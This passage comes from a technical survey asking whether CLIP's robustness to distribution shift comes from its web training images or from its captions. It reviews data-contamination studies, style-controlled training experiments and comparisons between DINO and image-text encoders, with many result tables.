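Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that they removed every highly similar image. They compared their similarity scores with those from a larger CLIP model and found rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six test sets. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one encoder, but two CLIP models could easily miss the same copies.

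*DataComp* used a different kind of detector, a network built to find copied pictures, to remove near-copies of test images from its web data. The network flagged about 2.8% of the downloaded images. At the chosen setting, about 90% of the pairs it flagged were real matches, and it found about 80% of all matches. A CLIP-based filter would have had to remove more than twice as much data as this network to find nearly all the matches. The best model trained on the cleaned data was still more accurate under distribution shift than OpenAI's model with the same encoder. Copies are therefore unlikely to explain CLIP's robustness, even if a fifth of them remained.

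Copy detectors are now a common way to check training data for vision-language models. *FineVision* (2025) used one to compare its images with 66 test sets. These detectors make mistakes. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), a detector flagged 1,195 possible matches between three web datasets and 25,417 test images, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images. Removing those 15 images changed average retrieval accuracy by at most 0.02 points. Copy detectors look for altered versions of the same picture and would not flag a new drawing of the same object.

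### The sketches that remained

The procedure matches LAION to ImageNet only on the closest image to each test image, not on the number of fairly close ones. After the removal for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had about 8.9 million images with more than 90% of the maximum allowed similarity to a test sketch, while ImageNet's training set had about 131,000. The CLIP model could therefore still learn from far more images somewhat like the test sketches than ImageNet's training set contained, even though none was closer than ImageNet's best match.

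Many of these were probably sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that if a test image is a sketch of a dog, their method removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and other things. The model might combine what it learns from those sketches with what it learns from photographs of dogs. That would be useful generalisation, but much easier than recognising a sketch without having trained on any.

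They did not try to remove every sketch because they saw no clear way to define the category. For instance, it was unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the images left after the removal for all six test sets, and trained new models on photographs alone.

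## Did the training data contain the same kinds of image as the tests?

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were designed to test whether a model that had learned from photographs could recognise drawings. They don't test this if the model has also trained on millions of other drawings, even if none of those drawings resembles a test image. Researchers call this problem domain contamination.

Removing near-copies of the test images does not rid the training data of the same kinds of image, because drawings of other things remain. LAION-200M still contained at least about 12 million renditions after near-copies were removed for all six test sets.

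In a 2024 paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION's images by style to estimate how much the remaining renditions matter.

### Sorting LAION by style

The researchers first used texture to define what counts as a rendition. Images with flat or simplified textures count as renditions, while those that keep fine texture count as photographs, even if they are blurry or have a watermark. A third category, "ambiguous", covers images with elements of both, images that are mainly text, and awkward cases such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand.

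One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. The team also labelled 1,000 images from each of twelve test sets. Two other researchers then relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

The team used 13,000 of the LAION labels to train two classifiers, one for photographs and one for renditions, both based on a large CLIP model. They set each classifier to 98% precision on a separate validation set, which means that 98% of the images it selected had the right label. At this strict setting, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions in that set.

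Running them on LAION-200M produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The other 64% of the images are in neither dataset.

The classifiers also estimate how many renditions each training set contains. The strict setting gives a lower limit, and the default setting gives a more balanced estimate.

| Training set | Images | Renditions, strict setting (%) | Renditions, default setting (%) |
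|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| LAION-200M without the closest matches to six test sets | 187.5 million | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Even the default estimate for LAION may be too low, since 26% of the 19,000 images labelled by hand were renditions.

Some of the test sets were contaminated too. Of the 1,000 ImageNet-R images the researchers labelled, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The problem was worse in parts of DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles: photographs, sketches, clipart, paintings, infographics and quick doodles. About 10% of the labelled images from its painting set were photographs. The researchers therefore cleaned the test sets by keeping only the images that the strict classifiers assigned to the intended category. This left 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R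 and 34,564 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch.

### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on three other datasets of the same size. One was a random sample of LAION-200M. They made the other two by replacing 13 million or 16 million of the photographs in LAION-Natural with images from LAION-Rendition.

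The table gives average zero-shot accuracy in per cent. The photograph columns cover ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs. The rendition columns cover ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the other five DomainNet styles.

| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
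|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Photographs and 16 million renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |

On the cleaned test sets, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.81% on renditions, compared with 39.58% for the model trained on the random sample. The photograph-only model scored 2.7 points higher on photographs, so it was not worse in general.

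The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in other ways besides its renditions, such as its many ambiguous images. The mixed datasets avoid this problem because they contain only images that the classifiers accepted as clear photographs or clear renditions. Swapping in 13 million renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.81% to 40.78% and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. The photograph-only model therefore scored low mainly because its training data lacked renditions.

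The original test sets make this effect look smaller than it is. The photograph-only model scores about 4 points higher on the original rendition sets than on the cleaned ones, probably because the original sets include some photographs.

A score of 17.81% is far above random guessing, so the model learned something from photographs that helps with drawings. But ImageNet models can also recognise some drawings. On plots of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the photograph-only models were much closer to the ImageNet-trained models than the models trained on LAION-Rendition were. The few renditions in ImageNet's training set don't seem to affect this comparison, since ResNet-50 models trained only on the ImageNet images that a classifier accepted as photographs performed about the same as models trained on ordinary ImageNet samples of equal size.

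More photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller datasets, down to 4 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the photograph-only model's accuracy stayed at about 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equally large random sample. If photographs could gradually replace drawings, this ratio should have risen as the datasets grew. The experiments did not reach the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used, which is seven times the size of the largest dataset here, but the ratio showed no sign of changing over the fourteenfold increase they tested.

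The filtering had two weaknesses. First, LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions, because the photograph classifier's precision was 95% on a further set of labelled images. These renditions would tend to raise the photograph-only model's score, so a perfectly clean dataset might have given an even lower score.

Second, the researchers did not control which objects appeared in each dataset. If some objects appear on the web mostly as drawings, removing the drawings also removes most of the examples of those objects. The model would then do badly on those objects in any style, because it had rarely trained on them. This effect is probably small for the classes in these tests, because the photograph-only model did well on photographs of many of them.

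### The photographic test sets

OpenAI's CLIP was unusually robust on five shifted test sets. Two of them, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, contain renditions, while the other three, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, consist of photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that removing renditions from the training data had almost no effect on the three photographic sets, where the photograph-only models had the same average effective robustness as models trained on LAION-200M.

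Training a model without drawings did not make it less robust on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. This is evidence against a plausible explanation of CLIP's robustness, which is that drawings helped it learn to recognise objects in unusual photographs. Convolutional networks tend to rely on texture, which most drawings lack, so training on drawings might have forced the model to learn shapes.

CLIP's robustness therefore seems to have at least two sources. Training on other renditions accounts for most of its robustness on renditions, but its robustness on photographs comes from something else, which this experiment does not identify.

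Web photographs may show objects from more angles and in more settings than ImageNet does. If so, domain contamination might explain this kind of robustness too, because the classifiers sorted images only by style and did not remove photographs with odd viewpoints or backgrounds. Testing this would require a training set without such photographs, which are harder to define than drawings. Part of the advantage may also come from using ImageNet accuracy as the reference, as Shi and colleagues argued, since none of these models was trained on ImageNet.

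In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains. This describes most of the advantage on renditions reasonably well, but it is too broad for CLIP's robustness as a whole. On the project's web page, they say more cautiously that having renditions in the training set significantly influences CLIP's performance when the style changes.

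### Mixing photographs and renditions

With separate datasets for the two styles, Mayilvahanan and colleagues could also look for the best mixture. They kept the total number of images fixed, varied the share of renditions, and measured overall performance as

√(a² + b²)

where a is the average accuracy on photographs and b the average accuracy on renditions. The best mixtures had between one and three photographs for every rendition.

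The paper is inconsistent about this range. The main text gives it as up to three photographs per rendition, but the figure caption gives it as up to three renditions per photograph. The caption can't be right for the larger datasets. LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images, so any mixture of 57 million images must be at least 72% photographs.

This shortage also makes the best ratio uncertain for large datasets. At 57 million images, increasing the renditions from 13 million to all 16 million available still raised the score on the cleaned rendition sets by 1.3 points and lowered it on photographs by only 0.4 points. The best mixture might have contained a larger share of renditions if more had been available. The formula also gives equal weight to photographs and drawings, and someone who cares mainly about photographs would need fewer renditions.

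In a second experiment, the researchers added renditions to sets of photographs of various sizes. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore helps a model recognize renditions, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, although the gains soon became very small.

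The results for the random LAION sample also suggest that a modest number of renditions is enough. By the classifiers' estimates, the sample contained between 4.5 million and 7.9 million renditions, but the model trained on it scored only 1.2 points lower on the cleaned rendition sets than the model trained on the mixture with 13 million. The sample's ambiguous images may have partly compensated for its smaller number of renditions.

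### Can CLIP recognise a style it has never seen?

LAION-Natural leaves out every kind of rendition at once. A model that has trained on paintings and clipart might still recognise sketches without having trained on any. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using much smaller datasets whose styles they could control.

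They started with the photographs in ImageNet-Captions and added DomainNet images with simple captions such as "a sketch of a lion". For each style, they tested the model on 15 classes, including lion, pizza and tractor. The model had to choose from all 345 DomainNet classes. Every training set included photographs of the 15 classes, but the renditions varied:

- Photographs only: no renditions.
- Other styles: renditions of all the classes in the four styles that were not being tested.
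- Test style: images in the style being tested, but none of the 15 classes.
- Both: the renditions from the previous two sets.
- Both, with the 15 classes: the same, plus images of the 15 classes in the style being tested.

The last set shows how well the model can do when trained directly on what the test requires. The table gives the percentage accuracy of CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, averaged over three training runs.

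| Training set | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Both | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Both, with the 15 classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles helped a lot with sketches and clipart. Accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had not trained on any of DomainNet's sketches. CLIP can therefore generalise to a new style to some extent if it has trained on several others. Accuracy on sketches was still 14 points lower than for the model that had trained on sketches of the right classes.

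Which styles the model had trained on also mattered. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clipart and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly reduced it. Adding sketches helped most with clipart. Other styles did not help with paintings, perhaps because paintings often have as much detail as the photographs the model had already trained on.

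The model clearly failed on doodles from held-out classes. After training on the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes, it recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7% of doodles from the 15 held-out classes.

The captions were a possible cause, because half of them named the style. The model might have learned to group doodles together by the style's name instead of by what they showed. Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with captions that never mentioned the style. The embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the held-out classes fell to 0.7%.

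They then identified the neurons that contributed most to each prediction and traced the connections between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks of neurons for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for the same classes in other styles, compared with 0.268 for the remaining styles. This suggests that the model processes doodles somewhat separately, so training on photographs and paintings of lions does little to help it recognize a doodle of one. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether making the model share more neurons across styles would improve its accuracy.

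Training on several styles helps with or without captions, and with more than one contrastive loss. Classifiers trained on labels improved from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches when they trained on other styles. In a separate set of runs, CLIP models with SigLIP's sigmoid loss improved from 19.7% to 26.1%.

The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced ImageNet-Captions with Conceptual 12M. A model trained on Conceptual 12M without any DomainNet renditions already scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding the other DomainNet styles raised this only to 51.2%. Conceptual 12M is larger than ImageNet-Captions, but it also contains many sketches and clipart images, so the test style was no longer new to the model. Such domain contamination can make a model appear to generalise to unseen styles when those styles were in its training data.

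Training a new model on clean data is expensive, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead uses an unlearning technique to make an existing CLIP model forget some domains. It also tests CLIP on 33 datasets that differ in how unfamiliar they are. The results suggest that fine-tuning for unseen data needs different methods from those already in use. However, unlearning may leave traces of the forgotten images, so it provides weaker evidence about unseen styles than training a model without those images.

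### Unseen combinations of class and style

Compositional generalisation means recognising a familiar class in a familiar style when the model has never trained on the two together. For example, a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats would recognise a sketch of a dog.

In the main experiment by Kempf and colleagues, models were no better at recognising sketches of 15 classes when their training data included sketches of the other 330 classes, although seeing the style in training should have helped. Models trained on the other styles scored 30.1% without those sketches and 28.1% with them. Without the other styles, adding the sketches to the photographs made almost no difference (19.2% compared with 19.5%).

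The researchers suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the 330 classes, because every DomainNet sketch in training did. This rule fails on a sketch of a lion, because lion is one of the 15 held-out classes and the model can wrongly choose any of the other 330.

To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but the shortcut no longer led it to any of those answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles in the training set, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The 36.9% is about 70% of the way from the photograph-only model's 19.5% to the 44.3% of the model trained on sketches of the 15 classes.

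The replacement sketches also covered a different set of classes, which could itself have helped. In a further experiment, the researchers kept these sketches and gradually removed the DomainNet classes that were possible answers. With two exceptions, accuracy rose fairly steadily as they removed classes, which supports the shortcut explanation. Classifiers trained on labels had the same weakness and improved from 22.2% to 30.1% with the replacement sketches.

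Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation could explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy when other researchers removed near-copies of test images from LAION. They accept that other factors may have contributed. The comparison with the removal experiment is loose, because that experiment did not exclude whole classes. Some less similar sketches of the same objects probably remained, and the model could have learned directly from those.

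Their datasets are also small, with roughly half a million to ten million images. A large web crawl has sketches of far more kinds of object, which might weaken the shortcut. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on LAION with its styles fully separated, but Kempf and colleagues propose LAION-Natural as a starting point for doing so.

Two other studies examine combinations of concepts at a larger scale. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) uses images with combinations of objects that never occur together in the training data, and links CLIP's success on them to how often each object occurs separately. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) instead counts how often pairs of concepts occur together in captions. It compares the probability of each pair with what we would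 expect if the two concepts were independent,

PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) )

so that a pair doesn't score low merely because both concepts are rare. The study reports that these co-occurrence patterns lead to biases in the trained models. The first study covers only tangible objects, because its method can't reliably detect style in images, so it does not test whether a model can recognise a familiar object in a style it has seen only for other objects.

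## Are image-only models trained on web images as robust?

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, a model that learns from the same images without captions should be about as robust. Researchers can test this with image-only self-supervision, which needs neither captions nor labels. The YFCC experiment by Fang and colleagues came close, but its last step used labels taken from captions.

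An image-only encoder has no link to class names, so it can't classify images zero-shot, as Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. Researchers usually add a linear probe trained on ImageNet's labels, which lowers effective robustness, as it did for OpenAI's CLIP. A fair comparison therefore has to give image-only and image-text models the same type of classifier, so it measures the robustness of the encoders and not of zero-shot classification.

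### How DINO learns

Most of the image-only models in these comparisons use DINO or one of its successors. DINO trains one network, the student, to agree with another, the teacher. The two networks receive different crops of the same picture, and each outputs probabilities over a large set of categories that have no names. The student's loss is

L = −Σₖ pₜ(k) log pₛ(k)

where pₜ(k) and pₛ(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category k. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so nobody has to supply correct answers. DINOv2 adds a second task, in which the student sees a picture with some patches hidden and has to predict the teacher's output for those patches.

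### The same 10 million images

*Data or Language Supervision* has the best-matched comparison. It trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the same 10 million DataComp images for 20 passes, then fitted linear probes to both. The table also includes OpenAI's official CLIP model, trained on 400 million images, and the official DINO model, trained on ImageNet alone. All scores are percentages.

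| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 10 million images | 65.8 | 53.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 74.7 | 52.3 |
| DINO, 10 million images | 66.4 | 53.5 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 54.1 | 43.0 |
| Official CLIP | 79.5 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 74.9 |
| Official DINO | 76.1 | 65.5 | 93.5 | 84.7 | 61.2 | 71.0 |

The matched DINO and CLIP models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a recreation of its test set, DINO's accuracy drops 6.1 points and CLIP's drops 7.9. CLIP is 20.6 points better at telling car models apart, but that comparison measures ordinary accuracy on fine distinctions, not robustness to a shift.

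However, the experiment's only shifted test sets are ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, and ImageNetV2 hardly separates data sources even for CLIP models used zero-shot, and does so even less with a linear probe. The official CLIP and DINO models both lose 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, although CLIP was trained on 400 million web images and DINO only on ImageNet. By the formula of Recht and colleagues, ordinary ImageNet models as accurate as the two matched models would score 52.8% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2, so neither matched model has any effective robustness there. We would therefore expect their equal scores whether or not captions matter.

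The researchers also looked for pairs of images that one model represented as very similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to group images that showed the same kind of object or contained the same text, while DINO responded more to colour and visual style. A model that responds more to style might be worse at matching a drawing of a dog to photographs of dogs. This is a reason to test the models on renditions too, since neither ImageNetV2 nor CIFAR-10.1 contains drawings.

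### The same two billion images

Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. They trained DINOv2-style models, which they call Web-DINO, and CLIP models on the same two billion images from MetaCLIP's data, with encoders of one to seven billion parameters. Their main test was visual question answering. They connected each frozen encoder to a language model, trained the language model on questions about images, and tested the combination on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the average score for encoders trained on two billion examples, and for Web-DINO encoders trained only on ImageNet.

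| Encoder size (parameters) | Web-DINO, web images | CLIP, web images and captions | Web-DINO, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 46.4 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 46.4 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | – |

CLIP is better at small model sizes, but Web-DINO catches up at five billion parameters. Larger image-only models do better only when they are trained on web images, which suggests that ImageNet is too narrow for them to benefit from their size.

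The content of the web images also mattered. Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Web-DINO model on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents. Its average score on questions about charts and text rose from 26.8 to 40.4, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP model of the same size trained on all the images and captions. Choosing suitable images improved this skill more than adding captions did.

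These results don't measure robustness to distribution shift, because the 19 benchmarks that Fan and colleagues list include ImageNet itself but no shifted version of it. Many of the questions are about charts and diagrams, which are unlike ImageNet's photographs, but the language model had been trained on questions about images before the test. Text also influenced Web-DINO indirectly, because its training images came from MetaCLIP, which selects images by their captions.

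Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report some of the missing scores in *DINOv3*. They fitted a linear probe to the seven-billion-parameter Web-DINO encoder and tested it on all five shifted sets, but did not test the matching CLIP models. The closest substitute is the linear probe that Wortsman and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's best CLIP model, because MetaCLIP reconstructs OpenAI's data collection method. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

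| Linear probe on | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 |

By Crabbé and colleagues' formula, Web-DINO has about 25 points of effective robustness and OpenAI's CLIP about 27, so an encoder trained without captions can be nearly as robust as CLIP on average. Web-DINO is almost 10 points worse than CLIP on ImageNet-R, as we might expect from a model that is sensitive to style, but 5 points better on ImageNet-Sketch, which doesn't fit that explanation.

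The comparison probably favors Web-DINO, because its encoder has more than 20 times as many parameters as CLIP's and received images at a higher resolution. Testing Fan and colleagues' own CLIP and Web-DINO models at equal size on these five sets would give much stronger evidence.

### Changing the images and keeping the method

The data explanation also predicts that an image-only model will become more robust if it trains on more varied images. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) provides a good test of this. They used the clustering method SwAV to train the same large convolutional network on different datasets. One dataset contained a billion randomly selected, unfiltered public Instagram images. They call the models trained on it SEER.

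They then fully fine-tuned every model on ImageNet. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores with the same baseline formula. Accuracies are in per cent and effective robustness is in points.

| Pretraining | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average under shift, with ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
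| ImageNet, with labels | 0.7 billion | 82.1 | 41.0 | 27.7 | 44.1 | 21.6 | 41.1 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet, SwAV | 0.7 billion | 82.9 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 43.9 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-22k, SwAV | 0.7 billion | 83.9 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 37.8 | 49.4 | 5.2 |
| Instagram, SwAV (SEER) | 0.7 billion | 84.5 | 51.0 | 40.2 | 54.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 7.8 |
| Instagram, SwAV (SEER) | 10 billion | 85.8 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 60.2 | 52.7 | 58.2 | 11.2 |

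The image-only model trained on ImageNet alone is barely above the baseline trend. Pretraining the same network with the same method on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images, adds about 4 points of effective robustness, and pretraining it on Instagram images adds nearly 7. These gains were measured after fine-tuning, which usually removes some robustness, so the pretrained encoders may have differed more.

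SEER is still much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues fully fine-tuned kept about 21 points of effective robustness, almost twice as much as the largest SEER model. The gap between the two models is 24 points on ImageNet-R but 3 on ObjectNet and less than 1 on ImageNetV2. A shortage of drawings on Instagram could explain this pattern, but Goyal and colleagues did not count drawings or other renditions in their data. The models also differ in architecture, training method and fine-tuning settings.

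Selected images can train a better model than unfiltered ones. For *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained one architecture for the same number of steps on several datasets and fitted linear probes. With 142 million random web images, the model scored 83.3% on ImageNet and 59.4% on ImageNet-A. With the same number of selected images it scored 85.8% and 73.9%, and with ImageNet-22k it scored 85.9% and 73.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises very steeply with ImageNet accuracy, so much of the 14-point gain on ImageNet-A may come from the 2.5-point gain on ImageNet rather than from greater robustness.

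Siméoni and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ObjectNet, which is easier to interpret. They started with about 17 billion Instagram images and selected from them in two ways. One method clustered similar images and sampled evenly across the clusters, so that common subjects did not dominate. The other retrieved images that resembled those in existing benchmark datasets. Scores are in per cent.

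| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 |
| Similar to benchmark images | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| Both, with public datasets added | 87.2 | 72.8 |

Balancing the images raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.6. Choosing images that resembled benchmarks raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 0.4. DataComp's image filter, which favours pictures like ImageNet's, had a similar effect on CLIP models. The choice of training images can therefore change an image-only model's robustness much as it changes CLIP's.

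### DINOv2 and DINOv3 against image-text models

Oquab and colleagues trained the final DINOv2 model on 142 million images. They took some directly from public datasets. After removing near-duplicates of test images from a pool of web images, they retrieved the rest from the remaining 1.2 billion by similarity to images in such datasets. According to a breakdown that Fan and colleagues reproduce, about 79% of the training images either came from ImageNet-22k or were web images retrieved for their similarity to ImageNet images.

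Oquab and colleagues compared linear probes on DINOv2 and a large OpenCLIP model trained on two billion LAION pairs. ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same, 86.5% for DINOv2 and 86.2% for OpenCLIP. DINOv2 was 12.1 points better on ImageNet-A and 1.2 points better on ImageNetV2, but 9.0 points worse on ImageNet-R and 3.9 points worse on ImageNet-Sketch.

The training images could account for much of this. Renditions are much more common in LAION than in ImageNet, so images chosen to resemble ImageNet probably include fewer of them. Models trained on LAION also do unusually badly on ImageNet-A compared with OpenAI's models. But captions may also contribute to the difference on renditions, and this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the images.

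DINOv3 does much better on renditions. It has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2, and was trained mainly on the selected Instagram images. Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear probes to it and to other large encoders, using the same number of patches per image for each encoder. The first three models in the table learned from images and text, and the others from images alone. The last column uses the same baseline formula as before.

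| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (Meta) | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 29.9 |
| SigLIP 2 (Google) | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 29.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 26.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 30.6 |
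| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 25.4 |
| Franca (public data) | 84.8 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 15.3 |

DINOv3 is within about 2 points of the Perception Encoder on every test set and slightly ahead of SigLIP 2 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Its effective robustness is about the same as theirs. Differences of about a point mean little here, because ImageNet-trained models are rarely this accurate and the baseline formula has to be extrapolated past the accuracy of most of them.

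These results show that an encoder can reach this level of robustness without captions, but not whether captions would have made a difference on the same images, because no image-text model in the table was trained on DINOv3's data. The amount of training also differs. The largest Perception Encoder processed 86 billion training examples, while DINOv3's main training run processed about 4 billion (a million steps of 4,096 images each).

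DINOv3 also trained on ImageNet's own photographs, without their labels. These photographs made up 10% of its training, or roughly 320 passes through the ImageNet training set in the main run. This may have raised its ImageNet accuracy, and it means DINOv3 doesn't show how robust a model trained only on web images can be.

### Robustness inherited from a larger model

The smaller DINOv3 models are competitive too. The ViT-L version scores 88.1% on ImageNet-R and 74.8% on ObjectNet, against 89.2% and 75.0% for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. The even smaller ViT-B version is further behind, with 76.7% and 64.1% against SigLIP 2's 80.6% and 66.9%.

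However, Siméoni and colleagues trained these models by distillation rather than independently. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large, already trained teacher, so it can inherit robustness that the teacher gained from its own data.

*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) describes Proteus, a method that distils DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The table compares a Proteus student with DINOv2's own ViT-L, which Oquab and colleagues distilled from the same teacher on all 142 million images. Scores are in per cent.

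| ViT-L student | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 142 million images | 86.3 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 71.4 |
| Proteus, ImageNet only | 86.2 | 73.9 | 59.8 | 68.7 |

The Proteus student's training set contained hardly any renditions, yet the student is almost as accurate on them as the DINOv2 student. It falls behind only on ImageNet-A, by 2.7 points. When the training targets come from a more robust model, a model's robustness therefore doesn't depend only on the images it trains on. For distilled models, the teacher's data must also count as training data.

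### Adding text afterwards

Researchers can avoid using ImageNet's labels by training a text encoder to match a frozen image-only encoder. Siméoni and colleagues did this for the ViT-L version of DINOv3 and tested it zero-shot against image-text models of the same size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
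| DINOv2 with text encoder | 81.6 | 88.8 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| DINOv3 with text encoder | 82.3 | 93.0 | 80.5 | 85.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| Perception Encoder | 83.5 | 95.2 | 84.7 | 89.0 |

The DINOv3 model beats OpenAI's CLIP on every set in the table. It trails SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder by 2 to 3 points on ImageNet-R and about 4 on ObjectNet, a larger gap than its ViT-L encoder had with a linear probe. This could mean that training the image encoder with text from the start helps zero-shot use, or that the newer image-text models had better captioned data.

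The test also introduces language. Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder, as well as two extra layers on top of the frozen image encoder, on captioned images. The extra layers could have learned something about renditions or unusual photographs from this data, so the zero-shot scores reflect both the original images and the captioned ones.

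## What evidence is there that language does matter?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that the robustness comes from the training images, but several studies have concluded that captions or the contrastive loss matter too. Some of these studies measure something other than effective robustness, so both they and Fang and colleagues can be right.

### Captions and transfer to new tasks

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with the image-only method SimCLR. Both use a contrastive loss, so the main difference is that CLIP matches an image with its caption, while SimCLR matches it with an altered copy of the image. The researchers trained both methods on the same images, with the same ResNet-50 image encoder and image alterations.

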